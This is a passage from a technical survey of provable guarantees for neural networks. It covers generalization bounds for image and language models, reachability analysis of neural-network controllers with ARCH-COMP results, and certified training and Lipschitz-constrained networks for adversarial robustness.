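| LLaMA2-70B, 2-bit | Tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

By a rough calculation, the formula gives a penalty on top-1 error of about 20 percentage points for a model with 70 billion weights. At 2 bits each, the weights take up 140 billion bits, or about 97 billion nats. Dividing by twice the 1.2 trillion tokens gives 0.04, and the square root of that is 0.2. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty is about 6 points. Larger LLaMA models fit the data better, but in these results the penalty for their longer files outweighs the improvement.

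Counting tokens also changes what the bound covers. It limits the average loss if the next token after each context in the dataset were redrawn, but it does not extend to new contexts, which user prompts usually are. A model cannot do well on the redrawn tokens by memorising the ones it saw, because many contexts allow several reasonable continuations. The restriction to existing contexts matters less in antibody design, where biologists start from known sequences and propose changes. For a 94-million-parameter antibody model, the bound on top-1 error is 19.4%, while random guessing has an error rate of 96.6%.

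Random guessing is also very easy to beat in language. Lotfi and colleagues computed token-level bounds for simple statistical tables, getting 11.3 bits for a table of token frequencies and 10.5 for one that also used the preceding token. The same kind of bound for SubLoRA was 10.49, so its guarantee is essentially no stronger than the second table's. The 7.61 bits for quantized GPT-2 is a more substantial result, because tables that use more preceding tokens grow so large that their bounds get worse.

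### Bounding an unmodified network

The results so far cover randomized, compressed or smoothed models, while the network in use is often none of these. Bazinet and colleagues bound the original network by comparing it with a *surrogate*, a second network that is easier to bound. If the original gets an example wrong, either the surrogate gets it wrong too or the two disagree. So

error of the original ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

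Any of the earlier methods can supply the first term. The second needs fresh examples but no labels, because it depends only on whether the two networks give the same answer.

The researchers tested this on a convolutional network for MNIST and on ResNet18, a larger image classifier, for CIFAR-10. They also computed two older kinds of bound that apply to unmodified networks. Norm-based bounds depend on the size of the weights, and partition-based bounds divide the data space into regions. All the results hold with 99% probability. Random guessing gives 90% error on both datasets.

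| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Norm-based bound | 314,000,000% | 3.8 × 10^21 % |
| Partition-based bound | 86.55% | 90.58% |
| Surrogate: best non-random coreset | 21.50% | 81.72% |
| Surrogate: Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Surrogate: model compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Surrogate: PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Surrogate: random coreset | 1.79% | 17.36% |

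The norm-based bounds are very large partly because the usual training loss keeps making the weights larger. The partition-based figures are already generous to the method. The original version chose its regions using the training data, which Bazinet and colleagues believe its theorem does not allow, so they used separate unlabelled data instead. When they tried random regions, which need no extra data, the bounds were vacuous.

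The surrogate learns from a *coreset*, a subset of the training data, and the remaining labelled examples are used to measure its error. If an algorithm picks the coreset after looking at all the data, the bound needs a penalty for that choice. Pick-To-Learn, another way of building such a subset, has a specially designed bound, but that bound still includes a penalty for the examples it selects. A random coreset needs no penalty, because the remaining examples are an ordinary test set for the surrogate. The tightest result in the table is therefore a held-out bound with a disagreement term added.

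The PAC-Bayes and compression results also depend heavily on held-out data. For the CIFAR-10 PAC-Bayes surrogate, the researchers first trained a network on 60% or 70% of the training data and built the prior around it. The rest of the training barely changed the network, and the KL divergence was only 1.62 nats, well below the formula's logarithmic term of about 10. In effect, the remaining data tested an already finished network. In the compression experiment, a network trained on half the data changed so little afterwards that the changes fitted into about 30 bytes.

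Bazinet and colleagues also computed bounds for two language models, DistilBERT and GPT2, that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They used the Huber loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answer and here cannot exceed 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT2 had a slightly lower test loss, 0.010, but a bound of 0.152, mainly because its surrogate was a poorer match. The researchers count both bounds as non-vacuous because they are below 0.18, but a model that gave every review a 50% chance of being positive would have a loss of only 0.08. The GPT2 bound therefore doesn't rule out a useless classifier. They do report error-rate bounds below 50% for both models.

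The disagreement term can be useful without any bound on the surrogate. A developer who replaces a model with a quantized version may only want to know how much the error could increase. For 4-bit versions of both review classifiers, the best limits on that increase were about 2 percentage points, even though the models were too large for a non-vacuous compression bound.

### Why not use a test set?

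If the best training-data bounds rely on held-out examples, testers could use those examples as a test set instead. In Bazinet and colleagues' experiments, the unlabelled sets contained 10,800 MNIST images and 9,000 CIFAR-10 images. If testers had also used the labels, and the networks had made errors at their usual rates, the ordinary held-out bound would have been about 0.7% for MNIST and 6.4% for CIFAR-10, compared with 1.79% and 17.36% for the best surrogate.

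The surrogate method makes sense when labels are expensive and unlabelled examples are easy to get. If a specialist has to examine every scan, a hospital might accept a looser bound if it needed thousands fewer labels. It would still need labelled data for the surrogate, but the original network can train on the same data.

Pure training-data bounds set no data aside, which matters most when data is scarce, but the penalty is also largest for small datasets. At 5,000 nats, the square-root formula gives a penalty of 20% with 60,000 examples and 50% with 10,000. Fitting the prior to part of the data is a reasonable compromise, because every example still helps to train the model. Training-data bounds also make sense when nobody can tell which data a model has already seen. Lotfi and colleagues did not know what text Meta had used to train LLaMA2. If it included any of Amber, an ordinary test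 on Amber would be invalid, but their bound would still hold.

Many researchers instead aim to explain why large networks generalize at all. A test set can measure how well a network generalizes, but it doesn't explain why. Compression bounds suggest a reason: a network that fits its data and still has a short description must have found real patterns. In a related experiment, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences and then quantized the models more and more coarsely. The models lost the ability to reproduce random sequences much sooner than sequences that followed a rule. But the first language-model bounds are weak explanations of why ordinary language models generalize, because they describe a compressed model that performs far worse.

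Göring and colleagues offer an explanation based on how a network arranges its data internally. They divide the training data into five parts, train a network on four, and test on the fifth. A *nearest-neighbour* rule classifies each held-out image by finding the training images closest to it in the network's last hidden layer. The bound is the sum of limits on the rule's error rate, how often the rule disagrees with the network, and how often that network disagrees with one trained on all the data.

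For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the bound is 12.4% and the test error is 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, the bound is 44.6% and the test error is 19.4%. Counting the four-part network's own mistakes on the held-out images would be simpler and give a bound at least as tight, so the purpose of the nearest-neighbour rule is to explain the result. To test the explanation, the researchers trained networks with a penalty that pushed images of the same class apart in the hidden layers. The networks still classified almost all their training images correctly, but their accuracy on new images fell towards chance. This experiment is good evidence that the arrangement of images in the hidden layers matters, but that evidence doesn't depend on the bound.

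Researchers can also use a bound as a training objective, as Dziugaite and Roy did. They cannot train on a test set and still use it as a fair test.

Even with these advantages, a training-data bound is no better as evidence for deploying a system than a bound computed from fresh labelled data, when enough of that data is available. Both kinds of bound assume that future data will come from the same source. Göring and colleagues report that their method also works under *distribution shift*, but they drew both the reference images and the evaluation images for that test from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of test photographs. Their bound is valid for ImageNet-V2, but it does not show that a guarantee from one source of data carries over to another.

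### Ranking models by their bounds

Some researchers defend vacuous bounds as useful for comparing models. A bound that was ten times too high for every network would still rank them correctly. But it would not guarantee that ranking, since error limits of 300% and 600% are compatible with either network being better. Only test data can show whether the ranking is right.

Jiang and colleagues checked this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and compared over 40 measures, some taken from bounds, with how well the networks generalized. Some sharpness measures, which are based on how far a network's weights can move before its training performance suffers, predicted generalization well. Norm-based measures often did badly, and some ranked the networks in roughly the reverse order of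 how well they generalized.

Dziugaite and colleagues re-examined this approach in their 2020 paper, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They argued that a good average can hide consistent failures. For example, a measure may work as the learning rate varies but rank networks in the wrong order as they get wider. They proposed judging measures by their worst performance across such changes, and no measure they tested did well by that standard.

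In 12 of the 15 possible pairs of Vashishtha's six MNIST networks, the network with the lower PAC-Bayes bound has the higher test error. The bound mostly reflects the number of weights, and the larger networks here tend to be more accurate.

Non-vacuous bounds can fail in the same way. Lotfi and colleagues estimated the quantity that their token-level bound limits, and across GPT-2 models of different sizes it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. But the bounds rise from 7.61 bits for the smallest of the three GPT-2 models to 10.47 for the 774-million-parameter version, so choosing the model with the lowest bound would mean choosing the weakest.

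## Tightening the proof in reachability analysis

A verifier for an image classifier analyses one pass through the network. When a network steers a drone, each output moves the drone, and the new position becomes part of the network's next input. Reachability analysis follows this loop for many rounds, and each round starts from the overapproximation left by the one before. Small overestimates in each round can compound until the computed set is too large to be useful.

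### Computing the set step by step

The analysis needs a set of possible starting states, the system's equations of motion and the network. A *state* is the list of numbers that the equations require, such as position and velocity. The network usually reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output steady in between. For each interval, the analysis goes through three steps:

1. It bounds the network's output over every state in the current set, often with CROWN's linear bounds.
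2. It computes a set that contains every state the system could enter during the interval under those outputs.
3. It takes the set at the end of the interval as the starting set for the next one.

If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for the whole period. A proof that the system reaches a goal requires the final set to lie entirely inside the goal region.

Treating steps 1 and 2 separately can make the computed range far too wide. For example, suppose a cart starts on a line at a position x between −1 and 1. At each step the controller moves the cart by −x/2, so its distance from 0 halves. An analysis that tracks only ranges computes a movement between −0.5 and 0.5, adds this to the position, and gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5. To reach 1.5, a cart at 1 would have to move right, but the controller moves it left. After ten steps the computed range runs from about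 −58 to 58, while the real cart is within 0.001 of 0.

*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) avoids this by carrying the linear bounds through the equations of motion. If CROWN shows that the movement is always within 0.05 of −x/2, then the next position is within 0.05 of x/2. A limit of r on the cart's distance from 0 becomes r/2 + 0.05 at the next step. Over repeated steps, the limit settles at 0.1 instead of continuing to grow, though it is still loose.

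### The wrapping effect

The shape of the stored set can also cause growth. The simplest shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes, which records one range for each number in the state. Ramon Moore developed the arithmetic of such ranges, called *interval analysis*, and published the first systematic book on it in 1966. A rotating square illustrates its main weakness.

Suppose a square with sides of length 1 turns by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides of length √2, or about 1.41. At the next step the analysis turns this whole box, including the corners the square never occupied, and the new upright box has sides of length 2. After eight steps the square is back where it started, but the box is (√2)^8 = 16 times as wide as the square and covers 256 times the area. After three full rotations the box is 4,096 times as wide.

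This is the *wrapping effect*, and it can ruin the analysis of even very well-behaved systems. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives the example of a signal filter whose output settles near 14. Each output is 1.8 times the previous one, minus 0.9 times the one before that, plus a small contribution from the input. Subtracting one range from another adds their widths, so the widths follow the same rule with a plus sign in place of the minus, and they grow about 2.2-fold per step. The computed range is 117 wide after ten steps and more than 10^33 wide after a hundred.

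Some growth in the computed range is real rather than an artefact of the analysis. *Practical aspects of interval computation* (Moore, 1968) works through a calculation in which step n multiplies the previous value by n and subtracts the result from 1. If the starting value lies between 0.63 and 0.64, the range after seven steps runs from −39.6 to 10.8, although the correct value is 0.112. Every number in that range follows from some starting value between 0.63 and 0.64, so the range is tight and only a more precise starting value can narrow it. When Moore ran the calculation backwards from a range 0.01 wide, the range shrank to 0.000002. A controller that steers nearby states towards each other helps the analysis in the same way.

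### Better shapes

One remedy for wrapping is to let the box turn with the set. Revol compares several ways of choosing the new axes. The best known, Lohner's method, recomputes them at every step. For a state with d numbers, the work per step grows as d³, compared with d² for fixed axes. Another remedy is to combine several steps into one before drawing a new box. In the rotation example, eight turns combined leave the square unchanged. Combining steps suits a fixed linear rule like the filter's, but a neural network's response changes from state to state, so the analysis can't multiply the steps together in advance.

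Modern tools use more flexible shapes. A *zonotope* consists of a centre and a list of arrows, and it contains every point you can reach from the centre by adding between −1 and 1 times each arrow. The square needs two arrows, and rotating them rotates the square exactly, so the set doesn't grow. But each new source of uncertainty adds an arrow, so a tool has to merge arrows from time to time, which makes the set larger.

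Zonotopes also have flat sides, while nonlinear motion bends a set. *Polynomial zonotopes* can have curved sides because they allow powers and products of the multipliers. *Taylor models* express the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small box for the remaining error. The polynomial maps each starting state to a current state, so wrapping affects only the small box. The drawback is that the polynomial can be long. A general polynomial of degree 5 has 21 terms in two variables and 6,188 in twelve.

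### Optimization and partitioning

In 2020 the leading method for linear systems controlled by neural networks was Reach-SDP, which uses a semidefinite relaxation. Everett and colleagues replaced the relaxation with linear programs, which give looser bounds but are much faster to solve. They used some of the time saved to *partition* the starting set into cells, much as verifiers split a network's inputs, and took the union of the cells' reachable sets.

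Their main test followed the position and velocity of an object on a line over five steps. The controller had two hidden layers of five neurons. To measure tightness, they compared the area of the computed set with that of the smallest box containing the simulated states.

| Method | Cells | Run time | Computed area, relative to simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP | 1 | 0.63 s | 849 times |
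| Reach-SDP | 1 | 20.31 s | 207 times |
| Reach-LP with partitioning | 16 | 9.87 s | 21 times |
| Reach-SDP with partitioning | 16 | 347.14 s | 20 times |

With 16 cells, the faster of the two relaxations took 1/35 of the time and was almost as tight. Every method except undivided Reach-LP proved that the object avoided a forbidden zone and ended in its goal region. Even a set 207 times too large was therefore useful, presumably because the controller had already brought the real states very close together.

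Uniform cells waste computation where the reachable set would have stayed small anyway. In *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) split a cell only when it is about to grow too wide. Their algorithm follows a cell for part of a control interval and predicts its width at the end of the interval. If the predicted width exceeds a chosen limit, the algorithm goes back and halves the cell in every dimension. Several small cells can share one analysis of the network, which usually takes the most computation.

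They also prove a limit on the looseness. The starting set's width contributes a term that scales over time as e^(ct), where c measures how fast the boxes expand. If c is negative, this term shrinks toward zero, but errors in bounding the network keep adding to the total. On the same kind of two-state problem, their method produced a final area of 0.0075 in 0.83 seconds, compared with 0.010 in 3.15 seconds for Reach-LP with 16 uniform cells. The gain was smaller on a four-state vehicle, where the best adaptive run cut the final volume from 0.803 to 0.787 and the time from 4.3 to 3.3 seconds.

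With both methods, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Halving a cell in each of n dimensions produces 2^n cells, and halving those again produces 4^n. Reach-LP took about 0.6 seconds per cell in the two-state test. The last column of the next table uses that figure for larger systems, which underestimates their running time because each cell would take longer with more states.

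| States | Cells after one round | Cells after two rounds | Time for two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 10 seconds |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 3 minutes |
| 6 | 64 | 4,096 | 42 minutes |
| 12 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 4 months |

Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, show that, for a broad class of differential equations, a program can make the looseness as small as the user likes. Given a tolerance ε, their algorithm always halts with boxes that cover the true final set and extend no more than ε beyond it. Earlier methods gave a valid answer if they halted, but few were proven to halt. The user must guarantee that the equations have a solution for the whole period, and for some other classes of system no algorithm can always determine what is reachable. The number of boxes also rises steeply with dimension. Zhang and Yap reduce the problem by one dimension by covering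 only the boundary of the set and then filling in the interior.

### What the tools can prove now

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, tests verification tools on systems controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks containing 23 problems. The systems have 2 to 12 states, and the properties cover periods from 0.4 to 40 seconds. At least one tool proved the property in 14 problems, and tools refuted it in seven by finding a real violation. The other two problems remain undecided.

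Eight of the 23 problems are variants of one aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, and they account for three of the proofs and five of the refutations. They are also simplified versions, because the original specification covers every acceleration a pilot might choose, while the tools assumed that the pilot always picks the middle option or always the worst. Of the other 15 problems, 11 were proved, two were refuted and two are undecided.

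The next table shows a selection of the problems.

| Problem | States | Period | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | Proved |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | Proved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | 20 | Proved by two of three tools |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Proved by two of three tools |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Refuted |
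| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | Undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | Undecided |

Results for the quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, depended heavily on the method. Six of its 12 states are uncertain at the start. CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, proved the property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which combines CROWN's bounds with Taylor models, divided the starting set into 1,024 cells and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could not prove the property, although simulations suggested that the controller worked. It succeeded in 9.5 seconds when the starting ranges were a hundredth as wide. Covering the full starting set would require 100^6, or a trillion, boxes of that size, and analyzing them at 9.5 seconds each would take about 300,000 years.

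The starting set also matters in both undecided problems. The cart has to hold its pole almost perfectly still between the eighth and tenth seconds, after hundreds of control steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control steps make the analysis looser. CORA proved the property only when each starting range was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original volume.

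The docking spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Its motion looks stable in simulations, but the set CORA computes "explodes over time", so it is vacuous as a safety guarantee. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. Another reason may be that the benchmark leaves little margin at the start. At the nearest starting corner, the limit is about 0.403 metres per second and the highest permitted starting speed is 0.396, a margin of less than 2%. With the range of starting velocities halved, JuliaReach proved the safety property in 7 seconds.

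The controller can matter as much to verification as the tool. One benchmark includes two controllers for the same robot, an ordinary one and one trained to withstand uncertainty about the state. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the other.

Progress has slowed on these problems. In *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) reported better results than the year before and speed-ups of up to tenfold. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach became much faster on several benchmarks and the other tools' run times stayed about the same, but the tools proved, refuted and left undecided essentially the same problems. The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, while verifiers that analyse a network outside any feedback loop can sometimes handle millions of parameters.

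Even a tight reachable set is valid only for the equations used to compute it. The single pendulum's controller is supposed to update its output every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it works. A fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller responds continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails because a simulated pendulum does not reach the safe range in time. Moore saw a similar problem in the 1960s, when a physicist blamed rounding errors for some puzzling results. Interval arithmetic showed that the rounding errors were negligible, and the physicist's equations turned out to be inadequate.

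### When a robot freezes

When engineers check a system before it is in use, a reachable set that is too loose to prove safety gives them a verdict of "unknown". The same looseness can leave a robot with no path to take if it computes reachable sets while moving and takes only paths it can prove safe.

Suppose a delivery robot has to pass a pedestrian standing in the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide. The only assumption in the robot's safety check is that the pedestrian walks no faster than 1.5 metres per second. In two seconds the pedestrian could be anywhere within 3 metres, which covers the full width of the corridor. If the robot needs at least two seconds to get past, every route crosses the pedestrian's reachable set, so the robot stops, even though the pedestrian would probably step aside.

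*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called this the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is dense enough, the planner judges every forward path unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless detours. The paper concerned probabilistic predictions, but a planner that uses sound reachable sets can freeze for the same reason.

Trautman and Krause argued that predicting each person's movements more precisely would not be enough to unfreeze the robot, because even perfect predictions of separate individuals can leave no gap in a dense crowd. People get through because they make room for one another, so the planner has to model that cooperation. The robot can then move, but any safety guarantee depends on people making room. In the corridor, the reachable set is already exact for the assumption about walking speed, so a tighter calculation would not help, and the robot can move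 only if its designers assume more about the pedestrian.

A slow indoor robot can usually stop without causing harm, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger, and an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air. Such vehicles need a backup controller that can carry out a manoeuvre engineers have already proved safe.

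## Changing the system until a useful bound exists

Besides tightening proofs, developers can change the system itself to make it easier to bound. Some designers argue that a system nobody can bound should not be used for a safety-critical job, and that developers should build provability in from the start. Civil engineers already choose structures whose loads they can calculate, even if a bolder shape might also stand. The argument suits neural networks because two networks can give the same answers but differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing what it computes, and training can make a network easier to verify.

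### Training on the proved worst case

Suppose a network scores a photograph of a cat as 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The usual training loss is ln(1 + e^(1−4)), or about 0.05, so this photograph barely changes the weights.

*Certified training* first uses interval propagation to find the range of each score over every allowed change to the photograph, then computes the loss from the worst combination of scores in those ranges. If the cat score lies between 1 and 7 and the dog score between −2 and 3, the worst combination is 1 for cat and 3 for dog, which gives a loss of about 2.13. The optimizer then adjusts the weights to separate the two ranges.

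This loss is an upper limit on the loss an attacker could cause. *Adversarial training* instead attacks the network and trains it on the altered image. The attack may miss the worst image, so the loss on the altered image is only a lower limit. The resulting networks resist known attacks but are usually very hard to verify.

Interval training favours networks for which intervals are accurate. The subtraction network from the first section would get a high loss, so training discourages such arrangements. This also rules out some useful arrangements. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the lost standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) to this restriction.

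### Why loose intervals train better

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that training with a tighter relaxation can produce worse results, even though it should restrict the network less. When they trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations, intervals gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, while CROWN, which is far tighter on ordinary networks, gave 70.2%. They also proved that with a perfect optimizer, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse, so the problem had to lie in the optimization.

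Training follows the slope of the loss, which works badly if the loss jumps. Balauca and colleagues give the example of a network with output 1 + ReLU(x + w), where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest possible output is 1, and intervals give exactly that bound. CROWN uses one of two lines as the neuron's lower bound and switches between them as w passes 0. Its bound on the output is 1 when w is just below 0, but close to 0 when w is just above 0. The slope on either side doesn't reflect this jump. Jovanović and colleagues also found that the loss of a tight relaxation can bend sharply with small changes to the weights, which makes an optimizer more likely to get stuck.

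To remove the jumps, Balauca and colleagues averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights. In one comparison, this raised the certified accuracy of CROWN-style training from 90.0% to 91.9%, above the 91.2% from ordinary interval training. The result supports the explanation, but the method has not replaced interval training, which it beat by less than one point.

### Mixing attacks and intervals

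The leading methods keep the intervals and dilute them. MTL-IBP adds the two losses together:

loss = α × (interval loss) + (1 − α) × (attack loss).

SABR first runs an attack, then computes intervals only for a small box around the image the attack finds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which replaces the attack loss with a comparison to a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. AD-CERT trains the student network to give the same probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on unaltered ones.

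None of these losses is still a true upper bound. That doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately. The interval bound's share of the loss, α, can be tiny. Melis and colleagues tried values between 0.05 and 0.0005 on TinyImageNet. As α fell, accuracy on unaltered and attacked images rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply.

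The mixture helps most when the allowed changes are small. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, interval training alone gives a standard accuracy of 67.5% and a certified accuracy of 56.0%. AD-CERT raises these to 79.2% and 65.1%.

### Limiting sensitivity layer by layer

Certified training still needs a verifier, which may take many minutes per image. In a *Lipschitz-constrained* network, the proof comes from its structure, and certifying an answer takes about as long as computing it.

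A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. For images, the distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate. No change smaller than

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

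can alter the answer. The numerator is the *margin*, and the factor √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises.

A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness if the Lipschitz constant L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A network constrained to L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34, which is enough to certify a radius of about 0.24.

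Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L for the network, but it can be enormous. Twenty layers that could each double a distance give a limit of about a million, and the certified radius shrinks accordingly. Designers therefore hold every layer to a constant of 1, often with *orthogonal* matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Adding a penalty to the loss makes the weights only approximately orthogonal. To make them exactly orthogonal, designers can compute them from a formula that always yields an orthogonal matrix, or use an optimizer that moves only between orthogonal matrices.

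Brau and colleagues warn that, even with the constraint, the certificates can be "correct but close to zero" unless the network is also trained for large margins. Doubling every score would double both the margin and L, leaving the certified radius unchanged. The loss therefore rewards the network for keeping the margin above √2 × L times the target radius. According to *LiST* (2026), a rigid constraint often leaves the network unable to produce margins that large.

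*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) gives the clearest mathematical support for the designers' case. Leino proves that for any classifier whose scores have a finite Lipschitz constant, some other score function gives the same answers everywhere and has exact Lipschitz certificates. Loose certificates therefore come from the choice of score function rather than from the classifier's answers. ReLU networks cannot generally achieve exact certificates, because their scores are piecewise linear, while the points at a fixed distance from a corner in the decision boundary form a curve. In an idealized corner where ten flat boundaries meet at right angles, Leino's formula implies that over 99% of the points in a small box opposite the corner are robust but get no certificate. A larger network can round off its corners.

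Lipschitz networks have nevertheless grown large. LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has up to two billion parameters, about 14 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. It avoids attention, the central operation of language models, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built substitutes with finite constants, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

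### The price on image benchmarks

Certified accuracy needs to be read alongside standard accuracy. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that always answered "cat" would have a certified accuracy of 10% for changes of any size. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, and the accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound.

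In the table, the LipNeXt rows limit the total distance instead of the change to each pixel value. A dash means the source gives no figure. Leino gives only standard accuracy for the ordinary network in the first row. Melis and colleagues trained the networks in the rows marked "unaltered images only" to copy a robust teacher's answers on unaltered images, and those rows show what happens under attack. SortNet is a Lipschitz-constrained design from 2022, and CoCa is an ordinary image model that Google published the same year.

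| Data and network | Year | Allowed change | Standard accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: ordinary | 2023 | None | Over 95% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10: unaltered images only | 2026 | 2/255 | 89.9% | 30.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10: adversarially trained teacher | 2026 | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10: SABR, retuned | 2026 | 2/255 | 82.0% | – | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10: AD-CERT | 2026 | 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
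| CIFAR-10: unaltered images only | 2026 | 8/255 | 81.3% | 0.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10: adversarially trained teacher | 2026 | 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10: best adversarially trained | 2024 | 8/255 | – | 74% | – |
| CIFAR-10: AD-CERT | 2026 | 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10: SortNet | 2022 | 8/255 | 54.8% | – | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10: LipNeXt | 2026 | Distance 108/255 | 92.7% | – | 55.8% |
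| ImageNet: CoCa, ordinary | 2022 | None | 91.0% | – | – |
| ImageNet: LipNeXt | 2026 | Distance 36/255 | 57.0% | – | 41.2% |
| ImageNet: LipNeXt | 2026 | Distance 1 | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |

The teachers' certified accuracy of "about 0%" is based on only ten images. The verifier failed on the first ten, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. If those ten were a random sample, the held-out bound would still allow a certified accuracy of up to 26%.

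At 8/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is less than one point below its accuracy under attack, so nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from the network itself. Compared with its teacher, the student loses 20 points of standard accuracy but only 5 under attack. The gap to the 74% network is larger, but scale accounts for some of the difference because that network also learned from 300 million generated images.

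The loss in standard accuracy almost disappears on easy data. For MNIST digits with changes of up to 0.1, AD-CERT's standard accuracy is 99.3%, compared with 99.5% for its teacher, and its certified accuracy is 98.5%.

The two kinds of allowed change are partly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by up to 1.95 brightness steps moves the image a Euclidean distance of at most 108/255. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% therefore also holds against changes of just under 2/255 to each value, and its standard accuracy is 92.7%. AD-CERT certifies more images but misclassifies about three times as many unaltered ones. Hu and colleagues used a much larger network and extra generated images for LipNeXt, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the method.

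ImageNet photographs have many more values, so the same distance is a weaker guarantee. An attacker who spreads a distance of 36/255 evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels changes each value by less than a tenth of a brightness step. Even so, the network's accuracy is about a third lower than CoCa's.

Progress at 8/255 has been slow. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) retuned older methods and found that plain interval training remains competitive at this radius. A 2021 version already reached 35.0% certified accuracy, so AD-CERT's improvement over five years is less than one point. SortNet's better result suggests that a different architecture may help more than another training loss.

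Kaulen and colleagues also report that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set, and that tuning on separate data instead almost always gave worse results on CIFAR-10. Each certificate remains valid, but the published figures probably overstate the share of new images that could be certified.

### Whether small perturbations are the right threat

A proof of robustness to changes of two brightness steps does not cover fog, a rotated camera or a sticker on a road sign. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a robustness guarantee may depend on a threat model that natural changes in the data do not follow. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. The certificate also covers only stability, so if a network confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the proof guarantees that it will make the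 same mistake on every nearby image.

One reply is that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement, because a network that fails at two brightness steps also fails for any larger set of changes that includes them. A better reply is that the methods aren't limited to pixels. A verifier can work with any set of inputs that can be expressed in its input format, such as those within the measurement error of an aircraft's sensors. A Lipschitz certificate needs only a suitable measure of distance. Brau and colleagues describe a certificate for text that measures distance in edits. With it, a single run of the network certifies that its answer stays the same under any edits up to a stated number.

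The reply works for hazards that can be defined as a set. Nobody has a formula that defines the set of all photographs of a stop sign in fog. For hazards like this, certified accuracy at 2/255 is better evidence of progress in verification than of safety on the road.

### Training a network to minimize its own error bound

Generalization research has a counterpart to certified training. In 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained randomized networks with a PAC-Bayes bound as the loss, so an improvement on the training data lowers the loss only if it outweighs the penalty for the KL divergence it adds.

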